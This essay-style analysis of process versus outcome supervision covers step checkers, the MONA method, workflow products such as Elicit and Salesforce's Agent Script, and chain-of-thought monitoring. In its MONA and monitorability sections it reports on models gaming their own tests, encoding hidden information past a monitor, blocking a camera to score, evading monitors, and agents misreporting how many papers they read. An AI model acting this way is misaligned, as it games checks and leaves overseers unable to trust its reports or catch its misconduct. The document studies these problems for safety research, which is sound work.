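The newest work trains step checkers with even less labelled data. Fan and colleagues gave a model a problem and a proposed solution, and had it write out its thoughts, label each step and predict whether the solution was correct. Training rewarded only the final prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong, with no step labels, raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. A somewhat larger but older model trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5. Part of the newer model's lead probably comes from a better starting point, but an earlier method of training the newer generation of model on outcomes reached only 45.3, even with 197,000 solutions.

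This extends what Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022. Checking the steps helps a model predict whether a solution is right, so training it on that prediction can also improve its checking. The written thoughts seem to be essential, because a version that produced only labels hardly improved. One older model got better at predicting results but worse at checking steps, apparently because it had found signs of a wrong answer that didn't involve locating the mistake.

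The third premise therefore looks weak for mathematics. Building a good step checker took hundreds of thousands of expert labels in 2023 and almost no expert labour in 2026. Progress has been slower outside mathematics. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the same training raised the share of first errors found from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often fails because of something it never did, such as looking for more evidence, so there may be no single wrong step to find. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. A system that searches documents also needs a check that each passage supports the claim drawn from it. Even within mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward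 models usually performed poorly on problems harder than those in the standard collections.

Better step checking also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K with different mixtures of step and outcome rewards. A program gave the step rewards by comparing the model's intermediate calculations with those in a reference solution, so the model had no learned scorer to exploit.

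| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone gave the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long chains with repeated steps and contradictions, presumably because the reward covered individual calculations and not how they fitted together. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that step rewards produced more valid steps, but these figures support that claim only for the mixture. With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% is eight solutions, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. But the result resembles XCON's trouble with rules that made sense individually but interfered with one another.

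### Longer tasks

All these problems are short. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) models how much a final result can reveal about an early step when many others follow. In the model, each later step preserves only a fraction η of the signal that distinguishes a good early step from a bad one. If η is 0.85, about 4% of the signal is left after 20 steps.

With n finished examples and an initial signal of strength Δ², results remain informative over roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps, where η is the fraction of the signal that survives each step. Emadi's example is a semiconductor factory with 10,000 test wafers, Δ² of 0.2 and η of 0.85, which gives 47 steps. A 50-stage process would therefore need at least one inspection along the way. Collecting 100 times as many wafers would add only 28 steps, so adding a checkpoint could often help a developer more than collecting more data. If every stage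 weakens the signal equally, even spacing between checkpoints works best.

Step labels therefore become more valuable as tasks get longer, but longer tasks also require paying for more of them. Emadi finds that the number of checkpoints has to rise almost in proportion to the number of steps. If people do the checking, the cost looks more like the ongoing cost of maintaining a rule base than the one-off cost of labelling algebra problems.

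The calculation depends on its assumptions, and Emadi mentions other theoretical work in which training on results needs only moderately more data than training on steps, provided the data cover the relevant situations well enough. R1-Zero also learned, from feedback on final answers alone, to write reasoning hundreds or thousands of tokens long and to recheck its work. When a model corrects its early mistakes, they are harder to trace from the result but affect it less.

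More data may fail for another reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that if a superficial clue predicts the right answer throughout the training problems, training on outcomes will favour the clue because it is easier to learn than the reasoning, so more problems of the same kind won't help. Checking steps rules out the clue only if the clue can't also produce convincing steps, a condition their proof assumes.

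### When step rewards lead to the best result

Suppose a customer asks whether a heater is under recall, and half of all such heaters are. An AI system can make two of three possible searches before it answers. The first finds the heater's serial number, and the second finds the list of recalled serial numbers. Neither result helps alone, but together they answer the question. The third finds a forum post that is right 70% of the time.

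A supervisor who rewards each step for its immediate gain in accuracy will credit the forum search with 20 percentage points and the serial number with nothing. The system will learn to start with the forum, and since one more search can't then determine the answer, it will be right 70% of the time. If it had started with the serial number, it would have been right every time.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) show in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that maximising step rewards is certain to give the best final result if and only if, at every point the system might reach, every action that maximises total step reward from there on also maximises the expected final result. The two quantities don't need to be equal, but a worse action must never have the highest total step reward, even in a tie.

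Giving an action some credit for later steps can fix the ordering. If later gains count with weight γ, starting with the serial number is worth 0.5γ and starting with the forum is worth 0.2, so the better plan scores higher when γ is above 0.4. Wu and colleagues tried this with small models that chose among tools before guessing a hidden target. Models rewarded for immediate progress looked only one step ahead, while those rewarded for the outcome behaved much like an exact planner. As γ increased, the models switched from the first behavior to the second between 0.5 and 0.7. The objective stopped violating the condition on the test cases at a γ somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95.

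A standard technique called potential-based shaping satisfies the condition by design. It keeps the final reward and adds Φ(after) − Φ(before) at each step, where Φ is any score for how promising the situation looks, set to zero at the end. Over a whole task, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(start), which is the same for every plan, so the best plan doesn't change.

But "best" here means whatever scores highest on the final measure. If that is a plan to deceive the people doing the measuring, shaped step rewards will preserve it too. Someone who wants process supervision for safety may need step rewards that violate the condition in those cases.

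### MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of process-based supervision that Byrnes criticised. It credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The system can still carry out a long plan, but only because each step looked sensible to the overseer. Training never strengthens an early action for leading to a high score later.

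The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, followed by poor code that passed them. The MONA version earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
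- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality predict the right decision perfectly, while cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to pass on nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor didn't catch it. Changing the nationality had no effect on the MONA model's decisions.
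- In a simple grid game, a program earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the program blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

In another experiment, the researchers based approval of the first step on results, by having a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the copy's success as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out several automatic methods of labelling steps, including ones that try a step and count the successes that follow. Those labels are among the cheapest to produce, so a developer who chooses them to save labour may lose the protection that made step supervision attractive.

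MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers to catch such tricks more easily than schemes spread over several steps, but this depends on keeping each step small enough to judge.

MONA also blocks good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would be a cheaper first response.

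### How much ability would approval cost?

Byrnes forecast a very large alignment tax for brain-like reinforcement learning, but part of the concern applies more widely. Inventors learn from failed prototypes which of their early hunches were worth following. MONA keeps that information out of the reward, so the system's foresight has to come from its overseer or from earlier training.

There are several possible replies. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced, so training on approval can take a system further than training it to imitate people. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such a system could even exceed human performance. Approval doesn't have to be instant during training, so the overseer can base it on extensive work, such as a prediction market or a whole research project. Nor does approval have to be perfect. In the grid game, the researchers could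 still get good play without cheating after adding heavy random error to the overseer's forecasts, though with very poor forecasts they had to train over more than one step at a time.

Overseers can also study a failed prototype themselves and give better approval next time. This would restore some of the information that MONA removes, but slowly, and only the part that people understand.

None of these replies shows that the loss would be small. The two experiments with language models lasted only two steps, and the grid game is a toy, so they are weak evidence about a year of research or running a company. The experiments do suggest that the loss would differ in kind from the one that held back expert systems. In all three settings a model or a program supplied the approval, so expert labour was not the main expense. A company using MONA would instead miss successful plans that its overseers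 could not recognise in advance, and a competitor that trained on results could still find them.

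## Who writes and maintains the steps in today's AI products

Most companies that build AI products rent a finished language model and arrange the work around it, rather than training a model on steps or results. How much expert labour they need then depends on who writes, tests and updates the steps. People did all of this by hand for XCON. A language model can draft steps in minutes, carry them out and rewrite them on request, which is the main reason to doubt that process-based products will cost as much to build as expert systems did.

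### One review, done two ways

In a workflow, people fix the order of the steps and a model carries them out, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. Either might be given the job of finding every economic study of programmes that British local councils could fund to get people to exercise more. Researchers who did this by hand searched 15 databases, screened 4,868 titles and abstracts, and kept 50 studies.

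Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, repeated this review and three others with a workflow sold by Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought. They typed in the question, and the software picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant. A model drafted screening criteria, such as whether the study was British and published after 2015, and judged every paper against each one. The software combined these judgments into a score and kept the papers above a cut-off.

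An agent with the same question might run a few searches, find some good studies about cycling, and then search transport journals without anyone having planned that step. This could help here, because the hand search had missed a relevant study in a transport journal. But the agent also controls when the search ends. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit's co-founder, described an informal test of this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview. His team asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. The general-purpose agents produced their analyses but, when questioned afterwards, responded that they hadn't gone through 100 papers.

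Either method saves a lot of labour. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* cites estimates that a manual review takes five authors 67 weeks and costs about $140,000. Drafting criteria with Elicit took almost no effort, but Lau and Golder still had to correct some of them because they didn't match the ones in the original reviews.

An agent can cost much more to run than a workflow. Suppose an abstract and the screening criteria take up 400 tokens each. A workflow that screens 5,000 papers one at a time has the model read 4 million tokens. An agent that reads 50 abstracts at a time in one long session also reprocesses everything it has already read at each step, which comes to about 101 million tokens after 100 steps. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the workflow costs $12 and the agent about $300. The agent could save most of the difference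 by giving each batch to a fresh copy of the model, but it would then be creating a workflow of its own. Both methods cost far less than a manual review, so running costs will seldom decide which one a company chooses.

### Tracing the mistakes

Elicit's workflow missed most of the studies in the original reviews. It recorded what happened to each paper, so Lau and Golder could find out where it lost those studies.

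| Review | Studies in the original | Kept by Elicit | Lost in the search | Lost in screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 14 | 31 | 11 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 12 | 27 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 12 | 21 | 8 |

Some of the screening errors were easy to diagnose. One breast reconstruction study met every criterion but was excluded because it scored exactly 4.8, and the software kept only papers that scored more than 4.8. In the physical activity review, Elicit kept nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit criterion against them, an error that an ordinary date filter would have caught.

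The search caused 91 of the 125 losses (73%), and Lau and Golder found it the least transparent step. The database Elicit searched contained 76 of the 91 missing studies, but the software didn't show why it had ranked 500 other papers above them. The workflow's records still showed which step lost the most studies, which would have been much harder to find out if an agent had searched and screened in no fixed order.

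Elicit could then work on the faulty step separately. It added keyword search in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported that, across 994 published reviews, its search found 95% of the relevant papers, abstract screening kept 97%, and full-text screening kept 99%. If the errors are independent, about 91% of relevant papers would get through all three stages. The hand searches in Lau and Golder's study averaged 94.5%, but Elicit ran its own test on different reviews, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

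### When a better model arrives

A new model can break a workflow that worked well. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers fit their prompts, tests and surrounding software to the behavior of one model. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrading disrupted its product. Several teams avoided training their own versions of a model because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade.

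A better model can also make a step unnecessary. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described a familiar pattern in which developers build software to compensate for a model's weaknesses, AI companies train the next model to overcome them, and the developers can then delete much of what they built. This resembles Sutton's bitter lesson on a much shorter timescale. An agent benefits more directly from an upgrade because the new model can be better at planning the steps as well as carrying them out.

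Stuhlmüller expects steps to last longest where nobody can check the answer by looking at it. A customer can run a program that a model writes, but when a model reports that no published paper contradicts a claim, the only evidence is how thoroughly it searched. A customer may therefore want a fixed search procedure even if the model could do without one.

### What companies actually deploy

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They called all the systems agents, but 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance, so most were workflows by the definition used here. One system for getting insurers to approve medical treatment always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was necessary, then identified risks. A model did the work within each task. Only one team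 let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams knowingly gave up some capability to get this control, mostly for the sake of reliability. When ranking their concerns, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This makes demand for fixed steps less secure, because a company that uses them only to limit its model's mistakes can drop them once the model makes fewer.

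Many teams saved work by starting from an existing business procedure, as the banks had when they turned their manuals into business rules. Models also saved work on wording the prompts, though people kept control of it. People wrote 34% of the prompts by themselves and another 45% with a model's help, and only 9% of teams used software that improves prompts automatically.

Testing still took a lot of work. Three-quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no standard set of test cases, and some of those in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples. The insurance team often learned of a mistake only when it lost money or a patient's approval came late. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the output. Some teams reduced this work by having a second model rate its confidence in each answer. If that model sends 15 answers in every 100 to an expert,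 who also spot-checks five of the others, the expert reads 20 instead of 100. But the team still needs the expert, and it has to test whether the second model's confidence ratings predict which answers are correct.

These figures describe successful projects whose developers were willing to talk, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Their data stop in November 2025, so the figures can't show how many teams have since handed more planning to newer models.

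### Why Salesforce put fixed steps back

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, moved from unscripted AI agents to partly scripted ones. According to Salesforce, a language model in the first version of its Agentforce product interpreted each request and chose every action as it went along, so no sequence of steps was guaranteed. Salesforce's customers could only write instructions and hope the model followed them. *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, published by Salesforce, says that agents in the company's own first deployments didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. Its engineers called the constant rewording of prompts "doom-prompting".

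In October 2025 Salesforce announced Agent Script, a language in which customers can fix some steps and leave others to the model. A shop could require its agent to confirm the customer's identity and the date of purchase before discussing a refund, then let the model write the reply. Kharrat, a product director at the company, describes six levels of control, from a model that picks its own actions without instructions to a full script.

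A Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, that 90% consistency was not acceptable in financial services or health care. At that rate, a lender that handles 1,000 applications a week would have 100 that hadn't gone through the proper steps. It would have to check all 1,000 to find them, losing much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. A script that always runs the required steps removes the need for that check, although the model can still misjudge an applicant within a step.

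Salesforce sells the scripts, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem they solve. But it had spent a year selling agents that relied on the model's own reasoning, so admitting their weaknesses must have been awkward. Longport, citing a report by The Information, quotes the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar: "All of us had more confidence in large language models a year ago." Salesforce also pointed out that OpenAI and ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, had released their own workflow tools.

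Salesforce says it recommends scripts "for now" and expects agents to progress to more complex work. Agentforce is therefore good evidence that customers wanted fixed steps with the models of 2025, but weaker evidence of what they will want later.

### How Elicit's method changed

Elicit is the closest thing to a commercial test of Ought's ideas. It raised $9 million in 2023 and another $22 million in February 2025, when it also launched its systematic review workflow. The workflow followed a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting the data and writing the report, and users could inspect and edit every intermediate step.

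That sequence suited academic reviews but not much else. Elicit (2025) acknowledged that customers had to leave its software to compare products using regulatory filings or map their competitors from press releases. The company had begun rebuilding the product around agents that spring and released a trial version in December. Its current Research Agent, launched in August 2026, searches papers, patents, clinical trials and a customer's own files, and produces cited reports, data analyses and slides. Elicit still sells the review workflow, which now extracts data from up to 40,000 papers and exports a record of how it selected them.

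In the new design, a model acts as an agent that reads the customer's question and writes a short program, perhaps "screen all these papers, then extract the side effects from those that pass". It writes in a small programming language that Elicit created, with commands for operations such as screening papers and extracting data. Elicit's software then runs the program exactly as written, so the agent can't skip 60 papers and write as though it had read them. Jungwon Byun, the other co-founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that the fifth item and the 9,999th therefore get the same treatment.

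Ought hoped for this arrangement in 2022, when *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* suggested that a system could divide up tasks itself. It removes most of the work people used to do to write the steps, and a person can still read them. However, it guarantees only that the steps ran. The program may be a poor plan, or the model may misread a paper the same way 10,000 times.

Elicit has also moved away from part of Ought's original thesis. The models inside its steps come from large AI companies, and Stuhlmüller describes them as trained on outcomes. Elicit does a little extra training, mainly to make large jobs cheaper. It therefore supervises the process from outside the models, so it can see which papers a model opened but not how the model reached its verdict. If Elicit succeeds, it will show that customers pay for readable procedures, but not that anyone can build a frontier model by process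 supervision. Part of Elicit's revenue goes to companies that build frontier models in other ways.

### How Elicit fares against general agents

By April 2026, Elicit had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies, according to its *What's going on in AI?* (2026). Elicit thinks the best fit it has found so far is health economics, where staff estimate whether a drug is worth its price. These estimates are hard to check, so this is the kind of work where Ought expected process-based systems to have an advantage. But Elicit also finds this work hard to sell, because organisations prefer to buy things with clear, measurable payoffs. The share of companies with agreements doesn't show how much they spend on Elicit, or how much more they spend on general AI tools.

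Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* (2026) compares the company's agent with rivals on 40 tasks based on real reasoning failures in drug development. Three language models graded the answers against detailed lists of points a good answer should cover.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Elicit Research Agent | 76.6% |
| Two general models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7% and 66.3% |
| Three specialised science agents | 45.6% to 48.6% |

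Elicit's lead came from a fixed procedure. One model drafts an answer, another criticises it using written guidance on common errors, and the first revises it. In preliminary tests without the criticism and revision, Elicit did no better than the other systems. So a step designed by people still improved the results of a very capable model. But Elicit wrote both the guidance and the test, so the test may reward avoiding the same errors the guidance covers. Elicit also hadn't published the tasks when it announced the scores. A competitor could copy the three-part procedure in an afternoon, though the guidance would take longer.

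The advantage is smaller on routine work. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) compared Elicit with ChatGPT at extracting data from studies. Both scored between 88.8% and 92.2%, and the researchers suggested choosing between them based on the review's needs.

General agents have been weak at thorough searching. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep-research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found only 25%, and the gain came mostly from listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones. This leaves room for a company that searches systematically. Elicit's early workflow found 39.5% of relevant studies in Lau and Golder's test, but that test used different topics and a different definition of a relevant paper, so these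 results don't show which product searches better.

### Do shared parts favour process-based systems?

Vendrov argued that separate parts can be cheaper because many products can reuse them and share the cost of building them. Suppose a carefully tested screening module costs $1 million to build and $20,000 to adapt to each customer, while training an end-to-end system costs $100,000 per customer. The module becomes cheaper once it has 13 customers.

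General language models change this calculation because they are shared too. If a company can do the same job by writing and testing a prompt for $30,000, the module saves only $10,000 per customer and needs more than 100 customers to pay off. Reuse is now at least as strong an argument for the large end-to-end model as for the modules around it.

Seventeen of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used commercial models whose weights they couldn't see, so they shared the cost of the models with the models' other customers. But 17 of the 20 also wrote their own software to connect the steps, because ready-made frameworks didn't suit their systems or security rules. Their test cases were seldom reusable either. One company that built voice agents had to handle different tools and local dialogue for each client.

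Some steps are general enough to share. Every drug company has to do systematic reviews in much the same way, and Byun argues that it makes no sense for each to build its own software for them. Since July 2026, other companies' agents have been able to call Elicit's functions directly. This could let a company keep selling a well-tested step even if customers prefer someone else's agent to do the planning.

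Reuse also gives companies a commercial reason to keep the data passed between models readable. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of systems combined several models. A developer who rents models from different suppliers can't train them jointly or connect their internal numbers, so the models have to exchange text or other standard data. These exchanges are readable even though the models' internal workings are not, but they would no longer be needed if a supplier offered one model for the whole job.

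### Instruction files as knowledge engineering

In August 2026, Elicit introduced Skills, written descriptions of research methods that colleagues can share and an agent can follow. Elicit's *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* explains that expert researchers know which sources to check, which questions to ask and which evidence to prioritise, but that teams struggle to pass this knowledge on. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s faced the same problem.

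Writing the steps has become much easier. A toxicologist can explain in ordinary English why a study of young animals may not apply to older patients, whereas Digital's maintainers needed about a year of training to work on XCON's rules. The instructions can also leave things out, because a language model can fall back on what it learned in training, while XCON did nothing sensible when its rules didn't cover a situation. This is probably why instructions can be so short. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of systems used prompts of under 500 tokens, at most a page or two of text. Some prompts ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that these were usually for products sold to outside customers, where developers had added many restrictions.

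Long instruction files have the same problem with interacting rules that XCON had. One line may require recent evidence only and another the largest trials, and the largest trial may be 20 years old. XCON resolved such conflicts by a fixed principle, preferring the more specific rule. A language model has no comparable guarantee and may resolve the same conflict differently on two occasions. Reading the file won't show how the agent will resolve a conflict, so someone has to run the agent on a range of cases and judge the results.

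Instruction files also go out of date when the model that follows them changes. The supplier may replace that model several times a year, so a team may have to retest a file even when nothing in its own subject has changed. Digital changed XCON's rules when its products changed, but the program that interpreted them stayed much the same. Models can draft the instruction file and run the tests, which makes each round of maintenance far cheaper than it was for XCON. That leaves the expert to decide which answers are right, which is hardest in fields like health economics, where there is no easy way to check them.

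## What readable reasoning costs and whether developers keep it

Elicit's software can record which papers a model opened, but not how the model judged each one. The closest thing to a record of that judgement is the chain of thought the model writes before it answers. Specialists don't have to write or mark this text, so it avoids the labour that the third premise is about. But it has other drawbacks, and in September 2026 OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

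### Why models trained on results write readable reasoning

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in enormous amounts of human writing, so any reasoning it writes out tends to be in human language. Early models wrote out their reasoning mainly when users asked them to think step by step. Developers then rewarded models for correct final answers, and models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at much greater length because doing so led to more correct answers.

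Writing helps because of how the models are built. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. If a problem needs 1,000 calculations that each depend on the one before, a model with 100 layers that can each do one calculation needs at least ten passes. To continue after each pass, it has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere, concludes that long chains of reasoning must go through the written text. The most severe harms would probably require sophisticated planning, so the text should contain some of that planning for a monitor to read.

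The other reason is that if training rewards the outcome and never judges the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of its reasoning, as Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, has tried to train its models this way since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company hid the reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, but also to stop rivals training their own models on it.

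That rule conflicts with process supervision. If training rewards reasoning that looks honest, a model may learn to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in an issue brief that process supervision may require training the chain of thought, and that future research might support doing so even if the text becomes less useful to monitors. A developer therefore can't count on getting the full benefit of both process supervision and monitoring.

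Developers did not set out to make reasoning readable. Korbak (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, called it luck in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* and listed four ways to lose it: the text could drift away from ordinary English, developers could train on it directly, other training could affect it indirectly, or new designs could move the reasoning out of text. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested earlier reports that reasoning becomes more monitorable early in reinforcement learning, and found that the improvement is not automatic and depends strongly on the training data, including how varied they are.

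### What the text can leave out

Readable reasoning is weaker than process supervision because nobody has checked the steps. The steps may be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, a correct answer about face masks came after the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The steps may also leave out whatever produced the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. In some, the researchers made one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the problem had only a few possible solutions, for example because only certain theorems applied, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In a third group, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the output,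 such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

The researchers scored monitors by G-mean², which is the rate at which a monitor detects the behaviour when it is present multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports its absence. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while one that flags all work as cheating scores zero.

In almost every test, reading a model's reasoning worked much better than looking only at its actions and answers. But scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model bends its answer to please the user. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early work that letting monitors read GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of hidden side tasks they caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, possibly because METR had only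 summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without them.

### The monitorability tax

The same OpenAI study measured one trade-off of keeping reasoning informative. The researchers pretrained a family of models, using about 100 times as much compute for the largest as for the smallest, and then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor at settings where they were equally capable.

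A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a large model running at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI called this extra computation a monitorability tax, and summarised the trade as slightly less capability for far more monitorability.

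An example with invented numbers shows the two ways of counting the tax.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning | Large model, longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Cost per answer | 1 cent | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Correct answers | 70% | 70% | 72% |

A company that wants 70% accuracy pays an extra cent per answer for the more readable model, or $100,000 a month if it answers 10 million questions a month. If it would spend two cents per answer either way, choosing the readable model means giving up the two percentage points of accuracy it could have gained by having the large model generate more reasoning.

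The customer also waits longer, 40 seconds instead of ten if the large model writes 100 tokens a second and the small one 200. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, but for a voice assistant it could matter far more than a one-cent difference in cost.

To maintain XCON, Digital needed trained people to keep up with every new product, whereas the monitorability tax depends on how many answers a company sells. It requires no specialist knowledge of the subject, and it falls as computing gets cheaper. The third premise, that process-supervised AI shares the costs of hand-built systems, therefore fits readable reasoning even less well than it fits step labels.

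The tax could still be prohibitive for the most capable products. A smaller model can replace a large one running at low reasoning effort, but a customer who needs the best available model at full effort has no such substitute. The size of the tax is also uncertain, even for the tasks OpenAI tested, because it trained each model only once and one of them was noticeably out of line with the rest.

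Developers may be able to reduce the tax by asking the model follow-up questions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's researchers asked the model, after it had answered, questions such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, then showed the monitor the reasoning this produced. Monitors did better, particularly when the original reasoning had been brief. A company could limit follow-ups to answers that looked suspicious. If it questioned 5% of all answers, and each follow-up cost as much as the original answer, its bill would rise by 5%.

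Someone also has to read the text, and in practice that is another model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all tool use by customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, at "significant compute cost". At least one leading developer is therefore willing to pay for monitoring on a commercial scale. But it is easier to pay for monitoring than to give up performance so that the text stays worth reading.

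### Reasoning that never becomes text

When a model reasons in text, each token it chooses from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries fewer than 18 bits of information, while the internal numbers behind that choice can hold thousands of times as much. Writing is also slow, because the model has to run again for every token. These limits give developers an ordinary engineering reason to try latent reasoning, in which the model works on its internal numbers without turning them into text.

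Recurrent depth is a limited form of this. According to Sify, which draws on the researcher Sebastian Raschka, the model sends its internal numbers through the same layers again, so developers don't have to add new ones. For example, a model might have 20 lower layers, 60 middle layers and 20 upper layers. The lower layers turn the text into internal numbers. The middle layers process those numbers, and the result goes through them again as many times as the design allows. Then the upper layers choose a token.

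With one trip through the middle, this is an ordinary model with 100 layers. With two trips, it does 160 layers' worth of work before writing anything, and with ten it does 640. The extra trips add no weights, so storing the model takes no more memory. For the problem with 1,000 dependent calculations, the minimum number of passes falls from ten to seven with two trips, and to two with ten trips. That minimum sets the least the model has to write, though a real model usually writes far more.

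A model with two loops still depends on written reasoning for hard problems. But going from two loops to 20 is a much smaller engineering step than inventing the technique, and a model that could loop any number of times wouldn't need to write any text before its answer.

### The argument over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth. TechCrunch described the use as limited, in an account carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days after The Information's report.

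OpenAI disputed The Information's story, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it had not intended this. Pachocki also said publicly that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This implies a limit on how much Astra can do between tokens, though he did not reveal how Astra is built. In the earlier example, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would cut the minimum number of passes from ten to five.

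No one disputes that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that Astra is less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

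Astra was a better product than Sol in other respects. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on reasoning text, some of that drop could have come from the text being less revealing. OpenAI's figures compare whole models, so they don't show how much recurrent depth contributed to these results.

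The critics were mostly worried about what would come next. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, feared a natural progression toward models that reason almost entirely in internal numbers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

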